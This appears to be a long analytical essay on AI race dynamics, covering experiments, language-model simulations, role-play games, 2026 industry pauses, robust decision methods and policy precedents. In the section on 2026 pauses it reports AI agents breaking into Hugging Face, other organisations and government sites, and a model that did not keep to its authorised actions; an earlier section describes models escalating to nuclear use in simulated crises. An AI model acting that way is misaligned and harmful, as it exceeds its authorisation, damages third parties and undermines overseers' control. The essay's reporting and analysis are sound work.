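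Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Players also earned units worth 2 pence each. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2 units. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them.

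Only winners faced the risk of a setback, in which they would lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their choices in a separate gambling task would be related to how they played the race. The data supported neither prediction.

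The higher rate in the 10 percent treatment is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added this treatment later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments are not statistically significant.

People responded far less to the risk than the payoffs would suggest. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 units each when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent. At its main setting, the evolutionary model of the experiment predicts unsafe play 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent of the time at these three risk levels. The prediction stays high at 60 percent because a player who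 switches to Safe against an unsafe rival loses the race and can expect only about 5 units, compared with 27 for staying with Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the human rates by making imitation much weaker. At the best-fitting setting, a player copies someone who earned 20 more units only 55 percent of the time. This fit only weakly supports the model, because half of all choices would be unsafe even if its four strategies were equally common.

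### What falling behind does

The experiment's best-known finding is that participants who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often. Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an exploratory analysis after their original predictions had failed. For a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level with the rival, the fullest regression implies a rate of about 57 percent when that player is one step behind, if both players chose Safe in the last round.

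This estimate is fragile. Its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the player's first choice in the race. If the player's own last choice was Unsafe and the rival's was Safe, the estimate goes in the opposite direction, with a rate of about 46 percent for a player one step behind. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when Unsafe is the faster option.

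The rules could also produce this effect. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can earn more by choosing Unsafe without risking one. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to a fear of falling behind, but a player who had given up on winning might also choose Unsafe.

The rival's last choice mattered more. In the same regression, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time does so about 65 percent of the time after a rival's unsafe move. In a different regression, which allows for some pairs being less safe throughout, the figure is 57 percent (p = 0.057).

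These results favour models in which rivals react to each other, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, over models in which each player chooses once. They give weaker support to the idea that a player who is behind gambles, which appears in the Oxford model and in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They count against the sharp thresholds in many race models. If companies responded as gradually as these participants did, a penalty set just above the threshold would change behaviour less than these models predict.

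The experiment cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. It also did not test how people treat a disaster that would harm both players, which is the danger in most of the earlier models.

### Language models in the same race

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as players instead. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into the same two-player race. Each model played against copies of itself at the same three levels of maximum risk, which gave 60 records of play per model.

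Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent, and people averaged 56 percent. The table below shows how five of the models responded to the danger. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
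|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas people's choices changed far less sharply. Switching as the model did is better for two players who always act alike, because mutual safety yields a higher payoff once the maximum risk exceeds 13 percent.

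GPT-5.4-nano behaved much like people on average, but Pham and colleagues found that the rival's last move, the best predictor of a person's next move, was a very poor predictor of the model's. People also varied much more than most of the models. A clustering program sorted the records of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A simulation with identical copies of one model would therefore miss unusual developers, even though a single reckless developer can matter a great deal in a race.

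The prompt can affect a model's choices more than the game does, so a modeller who describes a player's attitude to risk is in effect choosing the result. Pham and colleagues told some models to act as executives with one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to their choices.

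It is also unclear whether the seven models understood the race, because Pham and colleagues report no comprehension test for them. They did test Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the players' positions and 17 percent of those that required calculating an expected payoff.

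### Simulated nuclear crises

A more elaborate simulation raises similar doubts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

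*Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's summary of the study, reports that models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but never chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. By contrast, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The games may have discouraged concessions, however, because each had to end with a winner.

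Having a deadline also changed how well each model did. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. Which of the two looks like the stronger strategist therefore depends on the setting tested. These rates come from a dozen games per model against the other two.

Payne had no human players for comparison. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models behaved more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In the AI race, by contrast, some models were much more cautious than people. No single correction would therefore make language models' choices match people's.

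Language models can still help a modeller find gaps in the rules or think of moves that nobody had considered. But a modeller who uses them to estimate how often companies would cut corners needs to compare the results with human decisions in the same setting. Yuan and colleagues' simulation of AI insurance would need that comparison before its adoption rates could guide policy.

### Role-playing the race

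Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which people act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 participants.

In the standard version, two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree". It can keep some of these choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The tree ends in "radically transformative AI", and another roll determines whether that AI is safe.

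The facilitators saw companies race in almost every game in which research was public. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do. The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly often broke down because someone secretly defected. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost all games.

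That last observation is striking because many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. It fits the race models, but several features of the game could also explain it. Teams have their own victory conditions, and a session has to finish within a few hours, so players have little reason to hold back at the end, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. A team that delays deployment also misses the climax of the story, and a bad dice roll harms no one outside the game.

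Other patterns come more directly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, and found that governments were usually too slow. When countries have a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it wants to defect, which may give the idea to players who had not thought of it. An American government has to pass extra checks to nationalise a company, so it is unsurprising that nationalisation was easier for China.

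The results also depend on who plays. About half of the games took place in Britain, and groups usually heard of the exercise by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk. The facilitators found that players representing China tended to take safety seriously, which may reflect the players more than the Chinese government.

The record is also thin. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and much of the other evidence depends on their memory. The three facilitators also helped design the game, exchanged lessons and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. Running the same game with different victory conditions, or without a fixed end, would help separate the effects of the rules from those of the race.

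### The pauses of 2026

Companies' decisions in 2026 are worth examining because they had real consequences for the companies. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

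Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

RAND's prisoner's dilemma does not predict such pauses. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts them if the hazard is high enough, because firms then wait for safety to catch up. The two pauses came close together, as one might expect in a coordination game, but both companies had just discovered that their systems had broken into other organisations, so each had reason to pause regardless of what the other did.

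A two-week pause is also too short to test the models well. In Gan's main case, a laboratory that finishes two weeks later loses about 1.3 percent of its expected payoff. Even a laboratory in a fierce race would accept that loss for a small reduction in danger, or to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. A company that pauses only part of its training loses even less.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. An open-ended pause that depends on safety is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh describe. But OpenAI was also under political pressure. Earlier that month, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, September 2026) had reported that a senator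 was investigating the company.

In most race models, the players know the hazard from the start, and the first disaster often ends the game. OpenAI and Anthropic instead learned about the danger from accidents they survived, and changed course afterwards. A model that leaves out such warnings could overstate how long companies keep racing, or understate how much they speed up again after a quiet period.

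### A shelved release and a weaker pledge

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters said in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The Oxford model would predict this decision if OpenAI believed it had a comfortable lead, because a leader can take more precautions, and the opposite decision if OpenAI believed a rival was close behind. Outsiders don't know which OpenAI believed.

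Commercial interests could also explain OpenAI's decision to wait. Customers will not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI might be liable for the damage. The harm would fall largely on the company that released the model, so OpenAI would have had a reason to wait even if it were not concerned about a shared catastrophe.

Anthropic's change of policy in February fits the race models better. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version of its safety policy, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The Oxford model follows the same logic, and a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also want to drop a promise to hold back alone.

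Motives other than competition could have produced the same change. Anthropic may have concluded that its old standard for adequate safeguards was impossible to apply, or that the risk was lower than it had feared. The change was also part of a comprehensive rewrite of the policy, so competition need not explain all of it. And a company can drop a promise to pause and still stop a training run it considers dangerous.

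These events are a small and biased sample. Two companies made all the decisions, several of which followed similar incidents within a few months. Because a company that quietly skips a week of testing does not make the news as a pause does, someone who looked only at the summer's pauses would underestimate how much competition pushes companies to hurry.

### From players to companies and states

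Even if a laboratory result matched a race model perfectly, it would not show how OpenAI or the Chinese government will act. The experimenters tell participants what each outcome is worth, so a match confirms only that people with those payoffs choose as predicted. A company or government may have different payoffs, and its payoffs usually determine which game it is in.

The same behaviour can also fit several models with different policy implications. Players who are behind might take more risks because they hope to catch up or because only the winner can suffer a setback, and both explanations fit the choices in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Under the first explanation, hiding each side's position might make these players more careful, while under the second, the remedy is to make losers liable as well.

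Companies and states also make decisions differently from a person playing alone for a few pounds. Their leaders answer to investors, voters or a ruling party, can negotiate with rivals, and have advisers who work through the consequences. These differences could make companies and states respond more sharply to danger than the participants did, or less sharply if the people who see the danger cannot stop the project.

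Researchers would get better evidence by writing down predictions before a company acts. In Gan's model, for example, a small slowdown by one laboratory makes its rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large, but speed up if the prize is small. A researcher could record how much computing power the rivals used for research before and after the next pause, and see whether they slowed down or sped up. This test would require figures that AI companies mostly keep private, and a pause that did not follow an accident affecting the whole industry.

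## Choosing a policy when the parameters are unknown

A government has to choose a policy before anyone has measured how dangerous a month of AI development is, because having no rule in the meantime is also a policy. It can still use a race model if it looks for a policy that does acceptably well across the range of parameter values that experts defend, instead of relying on a single forecast.

### Models as experiments on assumptions

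*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) distinguishes predictive models from exploratory ones. A predictive model has passed experimental tests, so an analyst can run it with one best estimate and rely on the answer. Some very large models have passed these tests, including simulations of nuclear explosions, but most policy questions do not allow such tests. Bankes, writing for the US Army, pointed out that nobody can stage World War III several times to check a combat model.

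Modellers who cannot test a model tend to add detail until it looks realistic. Bankes illustrates this with a fictional combat simulation that grows to several million lines of code and eventually becomes unworkable. He recommends building several small models, each for one question, and running them many times. Each run is an experiment that shows what follows from a set of assumptions. The analyst has to argue separately that those assumptions hold in the world.

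This work produces an argument for a policy. As a made-up example, suppose that audits of AI companies cost society 2 units, that a catastrophe costs 100, and that audits remove at least a fifth of the risk of catastrophe. Audits are then worth their cost if the risk without them is above 10 percent. Someone who puts that risk at 15 percent and someone who puts it at 75 percent can both accept this argument for audits over no rule.

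*Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems* (Bankes, 2002) applies the same reasoning to agent-based models. Some systems are so complex that no simpler model can predict their behaviour in detail. Analysts usually look for the policy that performs best in a best-estimate model, but a policy tuned to one model of such a system may do badly in the real system.

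### Regret in two possible worlds

One common way to rank policies without a single forecast is by regret. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best available policy for that scenario. The example below uses invented numbers for a low-hazard world and a high-hazard world. It sets the loss from a catastrophe at 100, so a policy's loss in each world is the probability of catastrophe times 100, plus the policy's cost.

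| | No rule | Audits | Binding limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, low hazard | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Probability of catastrophe, high hazard | 60% | 45% | 10% |
| Cost of the policy | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Loss, low hazard | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Loss, high hazard | 60 | 47 | 25 |
| Regret, low hazard | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Regret, high hazard | 35 | 22 | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 35 | 22 | 12 |

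The minimax regret rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the limit. If the government imposes the limit and it turns out to be unnecessary, the government is 12 worse off than it could have been. If the government relies on audits instead and the hazard is high, it is 22 worse off.

If the limit costs 40 instead of 15, the maximum regrets become 13 for no rule, 1 for audits and 37 for the limit, so the minimax-regret choice is audits. Audits now do better than the limit in both worlds (6 against 42, and 47 against 50).

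The choice between audits and the limit changes when the limit costs 20. If the limit costs C, its regret in the low-hazard world is C − 3, and the regret of audits in the high-hazard world is 37 − C as long as C is below 37. These are equal when C is 20, so a government that accepted the other numbers would only have to find out whether the limit costs more or less than 20.

Minimising expected loss requires a probability p that the hazard is high. With the limit at its original cost of 15, the expected losses are

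- no rule: 5 + 55p
- audits: 6 + 41p
- limit: 17 + 8p.

Having no rule does as well as audits when 14p = 1, which is a p of about 7 percent. Audits do as well as the limit when 33p = 11, which is a p of about 33 percent. Having no rule is best below 7 percent, audits are best between 7 and 33 percent, and the limit is best above 33 percent.

The two methods can lead to different choices. At p = 20 percent, audits have an expected loss of 14.2 and the limit 18.6, but the limit is still the minimax regret choice. This would be true even at p = 1 percent, because the regret calculation doesn't use p. Ignoring p is wasteful if there is good evidence about it. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on p, but they may still agree on a policy. For example, ministers whose estimates run from 10 to 30 percent would all choose audits if they minimised expected loss. If their estimates run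 from 5 to 60 percent, minimising expected loss would lead them to three different policies, and they could use minimax regret to choose one without first settling whose estimate is right.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) extends this comparison to many scenarios and uses the results to improve the policies. RAND describes it as a framework for identifying strategies that may be robust, finding their vulnerabilities and weighing the trade-offs between them.

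An analyst begins by listing the policies, the uncertain inputs and the results that matter, ideally with the people who disagree about them. Suppose the three policies are the same as before, but the risk of catastrophe without a rule is between 0 and 60 percent, and audits remove between 0 and 50 percent of that risk. The limit always removes 80 percent of the risk and costs 15. The government wants a policy with regret of at most 10.

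The list can also include different forms of the model. The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) chooses the policy with the lowest maximum regret across several model structures. An analyst could also treat different race models as scenarios, but would first have to express their results in a common unit, because a payoff in RAND's two-country game and a month of delay in Gan's model are not directly comparable.

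Next, the analyst runs every policy in every scenario. If the risk without a rule is 50 percent and audits remove a tenth of it, the losses are 50 for no rule, 47 for audits and 25 for the limit, so audits have a regret of 22. In 1,000 scenarios spread evenly over the two ranges, having no rule misses the government's target about 494 times, audits 269 times and the limit 114 times. These counts depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities.

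The analyst then looks for what the failures have in common, a step known as scenario discovery. The limit fails only when the risk without a rule is at most 10 percent. Whether audits fail depends on both inputs. A computer can search for a simple description of those failures with the Patient Rule Induction Method, which starts with all the scenarios and repeatedly trims a thin slice off one input's range. Each time, it picks the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining scenarios.

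One such description for audits covers the scenarios where the risk without a rule is above 35 percent and audits remove less than 30 percent of it. There are 250 of these among the 1,000 scenarios, and audits fail in about 224 of them, which is 83 percent of all the scenarios where audits fail. A narrower description, with a risk above 40 percent and audits that remove less than 25 percent of it, covers 167 scenarios. Audits fail in nearly all of these, but the description includes only 62 percent of all the failures. The analyst has to decide how many failures to leave out to get a more accurate description.

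The government can use either description to decide what to investigate. The probability of catastrophe may stay in dispute for years, but a government can start learning what audits achieve by carrying some out. It can also revise the policy to deal with the failures, for instance by adding a limit that applies only under certain conditions, and test the revised version in the same scenarios.

### Plans that change with the evidence

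An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what to watch for and how to respond if it appears. In the example with two worlds, the government could start with audits and spend 1 more on preparing a limit, perhaps by passing the law in advance. If the hazard is low, the loss is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the regret is 2.

If the hazard is high and a warning comes in time, the government imposes the limit. Suppose that the late start raises the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 15 percent. The loss is then 15 + 3 + 15 = 33, and the regret is 8. Without a timely warning, the loss is 48 and the regret is 23. If warnings come in time in more than 73 percent of cases, the plan's average regret in the high-hazard world is below 12, which is the regret from an immediate limit in the low-hazard world. False alarms do less damage. Each would add at most 15 to the loss in the low-hazard world, so even if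 they happened half the time, the average regret there would be at most 9.5.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models under human direction, suggests watching for signs such as AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. Sarma and colleagues want AI laboratories to track the automation of their own research, but expect the laboratories to be reluctant to share the figures unless their competitors do too.

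A useful sign has to come early enough for the government to act. In Gan's main case, a sign at the halfway point of the capability scale would leave only three months to impose and enforce a limit. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerged in the late 2020s. A government that expects late warnings has to prepare more or act before the evidence is clear.

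### Proposals for AI governance

Few people have tried to apply these methods to AI governance. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, says its author knew of no one doing so. Some race models contain parts of the method, such as Fudenberg and Koh's map of thresholds and Gan's refitted results. These models show when companies' behaviour changes, but they do not test a list of government policies and revise the ones that fail.

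The LessWrong proposal would have software generate tens of thousands of scenarios, which policy institutes could adapt to test their own plans. Its main example is a Chinese move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The scenarios would vary whether China blockades or invades the island, whether the chip factories survive, and whether the United States has stockpiled chips. The proposal acknowledges that institutes using the same base model might all overlook the same danger. AI companies could also use a public version to predict what the institutes would do and reach officials before them.

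*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write the scenarios, including some that current safety policies do not cover, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control but cannot improve itself. AI laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would then check the responses for gaps and incompatible plans. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

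Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped investing in prevention when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. Registered plans would not locate the threshold for AI, but each party would know more about how the others intended to respond. Modellers could also use the plans, instead of the current guesswork, as decision rules for simulated laboratories. But companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. Mengesha notes that precise triggers limit managers' discretion and weaken a company's bargaining position with regulators and competitors.

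Other work shares some of RDM's aims. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its long-term options open. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators who can act early and adjust quickly. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI for an analysis that it argues would otherwise be too expensive to do at scale.

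RAND also runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants respond to a crisis involving advanced AI. Girven says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. After a series of exercises built on a biological scenario, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed measures including better biological surveillance and early warning. An exercise like this can reveal that officials lack a plan or a legal power. It covers one scenario at a time, so it cannot show how a proposed measure would perform in hundreds of others.

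### Who chooses the scenarios and policies

RDM reduces the need to agree on probabilities, but an analyst still decides which scenarios and policies to include. With minimax regret, even adding a policy that nobody adopts can change which policy is chosen. Suppose someone adds subsidies for faster AI development to the original two-world example. The subsidies bring economic gains of 15, and the probability of catastrophe under them is 8 percent if the hazard is low and 80 percent if it is high, so their losses are −7 and 65, respectively.

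The best possible loss in the low-hazard world is now −7 instead of 5, which adds 12 to the regret of every other policy there. The limit's maximum regret rises from 12 to 24, while the maximum regret of audits stays at 22 because it comes from the high-hazard world. The subsidies rank last under the rule, with a maximum regret of 40, but adding them moves audits ahead of the limit. An industry group could therefore defeat a limit by getting a reckless policy that does well in the low-hazard world onto the list. Expected loss does not have this weakness, because adding the subsidies does not change how audits compare with the limit.

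*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that this problem is very common with minimax regret, but also describes Stoye's defence of the rule. Under Stoye's axioms, adding a policy that is not chosen can change the choice only if that policy beats all the existing ones in at least one scenario. The subsidies do so in the low-hazard world, where a government that imposed a limit would have missed a large gain. This defence is reasonable if the gain is real, but if the figure is a lobbyist's optimistic estimate, the government should check it before calculating regrets.

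*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends that experts, decision-makers and the public develop policies together, using several models instead of one. Opponents of a limit could add the scenarios in which it does the most harm, and its supporters could add those in which audits fail. This makes a one-sided list of scenarios less likely. However, the participants may all overlook the same possibility, and companies can usually afford more analysts than the public can.

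### When one extreme scenario decides

The choice under minimax regret can also depend entirely on one extreme scenario. When the limit costs 40, the maximum regret is 1 for audits and 37 for the limit, so minimax regret selects audits. Adding a third world, in which catastrophe is certain without a rule, 95 percent likely with audits and 10 percent likely with a limit, reverses that choice. The losses there are 100, 97 and 50, so audits have a regret of 47, which exceeds the limit's maximum of 37. Minimax regret therefore selects the limit, however improbable the third world is.

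Defenders of the rule can reply that governments regulate AI largely because of extreme cases, which an average could hide. This is a good reason to include an extreme case in the analysis, but a weak reason to let it outweigh all the other cases when hardly anyone considers it plausible.

The climate study also considers mean regret, which is less sensitive to a single scenario. If 50 of 100 scenarios are the low-hazard world, 49 the high-hazard world and one the extreme world, audits have a mean regret of about 1 and the limit about 20. But mean regret ranks policies in the same order as expected loss does when every scenario is treated as equally likely. Each kind of world's share of the scenarios therefore acts as its probability, and an analyst could favour the limit by including more variants of the extreme world.

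A government can instead ask how probable the extreme world would have to be to change its choice of policy. If the only alternative is the high-hazard world, the limit has the lower expected loss when the extreme world's probability is above 6 percent. If the only alternative is the low-hazard world, the threshold is about 43 percent.

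## How similar models have served other public decisions

Governments have relied on formal models with doubtful inputs for earlier decisions, some of which are now old enough to judge. Game theorists helped the United States auction radio frequencies, an epidemic simulation influenced Britain's response to COVID-19, and models combining climate science and economics have helped governments price carbon emissions. The models gave much better guidance on auctions than on carbon prices.

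### Selling the airwaves

For a long time, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, awarded most radio licences after hearings that became highly political. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* (2020), the economist Ronald Coase proposed a market instead in 1959 but did not specify how to run it. Congress allowed lotteries in the 1980s and auctions in 1993. The FCC then asked economists which auction rules would put the frequencies to efficient use, encourage new technology and prevent a few companies from buying too many licences.

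In *Progress in Economics* (2009), Alexandrova and Northcott examine how much of the auctions' outcome game theory explains. Theorists knew, for example, about the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimates the item's value. As an invented example, suppose a licence is worth 100 to each of five bidders, whose estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. The highest estimate averages about 113, so a winner that bid its own estimate would lose about 13 on average. In an open auction, bidders see each other's bids and can correct their estimates, so they have less reason to bid cautiously. But open bidding also makes collusion easier, which lowers prices, and the theory did not show which effect was stronger.

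The theory also did not settle whether companies should be able to bid for packages of licences, because the answer depended on how much owning one licence added to the value of another, which nobody knew. No model covered the whole auction. Most assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets who competed for a single item, whereas the FCC was selling hundreds of licences.

The FCC chose an open auction of all the licences at once. After each round, bidders saw the latest bids and could raise their own or switch to other licences. The auction ended when nobody made a new bid. A company that bid too little lost the right to bid as much in later rounds, and one that withdrew a bid paid a penalty out of its deposit. The full rules were more than 130 pages long.

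Charles Plott, an experimental economist at the California Institute of Technology, tested auction rules in the laboratory. In some auctions with a steadily rising price, participants stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they did not want. They did this more when they could tell that rivals were still bidding, which even the click of a key could reveal. Plott also found that the effect of one rule depended on the other rules and on the software, so his team tested complete designs. Students took part in mock auctions with the FCC's software. The team then paid them to look for ways to derail the auction, and used a second program to check the FCC's calculations.

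Seven spectrum auctions between 1994 and 1996 raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. Similar licences sold for similar prices and companies resold few of them, which suggests that most went to the bidders who valued them highly. Researchers could not observe those values directly, so they compared real price movements with those in laboratory auctions, where they had set the values themselves and knew that the final prices were efficient. The price movements were very similar. However, Alexandrova and Northcott cite one critic, Nik-Khah, who thinks the auctions succeeded only in raising money and failed at other goals, such as bringing wireless technology to rural areas.

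Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that game theory was necessary but not sufficient for designing the auctions. It gave the economists rules to try, but the experiments justified the final choice. The auctions' success is therefore evidence for one combination of rules and software, not for any of the models. Alexandrova and Northcott compare the economists to the engineers of a racing team, since all the teams know the same physics but those with the largest testing budgets usually win.

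Auctions abroad support this view. New Zealand's designers had much the same theory available in the early 1990s, but they set no minimum price and charged the winner the second-highest bid. A student won a television licence with a $5 bid and paid nothing because nobody else had bid. In 2000, six years after the first FCC auction, Switzerland offered four licences and let companies agree on joint bids. The number of bidders fell from nine to four, and the licences sold for one-fifteenth of what the government had hoped for.

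Because theory gave no clear answer, there was also room for lobbying. Telecommunications companies hired their own game theorists, who could argue that the proposals that suited their employers were the most efficient.

### A simulated epidemic

In March 2020, the British government had to decide how strictly to limit contact between people. A team at Imperial College London used CovidSim, an agent-based model adapted from an earlier one for influenza, to estimate how different measures would affect deaths and the demand for hospital care. The results helped turn the government away from herd immunity, in which enough people become immune to stop the disease from spreading, and towards suppressing the virus. The government relied only partly on CovidSim, and other groups had their own models.

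CovidSim distributes simulated people across the country according to population density and lets them infect each other at home, at work, and in schools and universities. In its suppression scenarios, social distancing and school closures begin when new intensive-care cases exceed a set number per week and end when cases fall below a lower number.

In 2021, researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a sensitivity study of the code. They counted 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. They tested 60, chose 19 to vary together, and ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Distancing and closures began at 60 new intensive-care cases a week in the strict scenario and at 400 in the other.

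Three parameters explained about half of the variance in deaths in the strict scenario and two thirds in the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how much social distancing reduced contact, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated themselves. The last two depend on human behaviour and policy, so virologists could not have measured them in a laboratory.

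The study also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty in its inputs. On average, an input's standard deviation was about 20 percent of its mean. For predicted deaths, the figure was 61 percent in the strict scenario and 39 percent in the looser one, roughly three times and twice the input average. With the Imperial team's original inputs, the model predicted about 9,000 deaths over 800 days in the strict scenario. The average across the new runs was nearly double that, and a few unlikely runs reached five or six times as many.

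An error in an epidemic's estimated growth rate compounds over time because infections multiply. After 24 days, 100 infections become 6,400 if they double every four days, but 25,600 if they double every three. Errors compound in the same way in a race model where better AI speeds up AI research.

The actual death toll was well outside the range predicted in the strict scenario, and the predictions in the looser scenario were only somewhat better. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both. But the researchers who tested the code stress that the Imperial team had not claimed to predict the death toll. The team's main message was that Britain needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. The sensitivity study did not test that message, because both of its scenarios already combined several measures. A government can also decide whether to act with a much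 rougher estimate than it needs to plan hospital beds.

Officials could also correct the model's errors as the epidemic went on, since deaths and hospital admissions showed within weeks whether the virus was spreading faster than expected. The simulated policy had some correction built in, because a faster epidemic would fill intensive-care beds sooner and trigger distancing earlier.

### The price of carbon

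Climate-economy models, also called integrated assessment models, estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A government can use this figure to set a carbon tax or to decide whether a regulation is worth its cost. The models estimate how much warming emissions cause and how much income is lost to that warming, then convert future losses into a present value.

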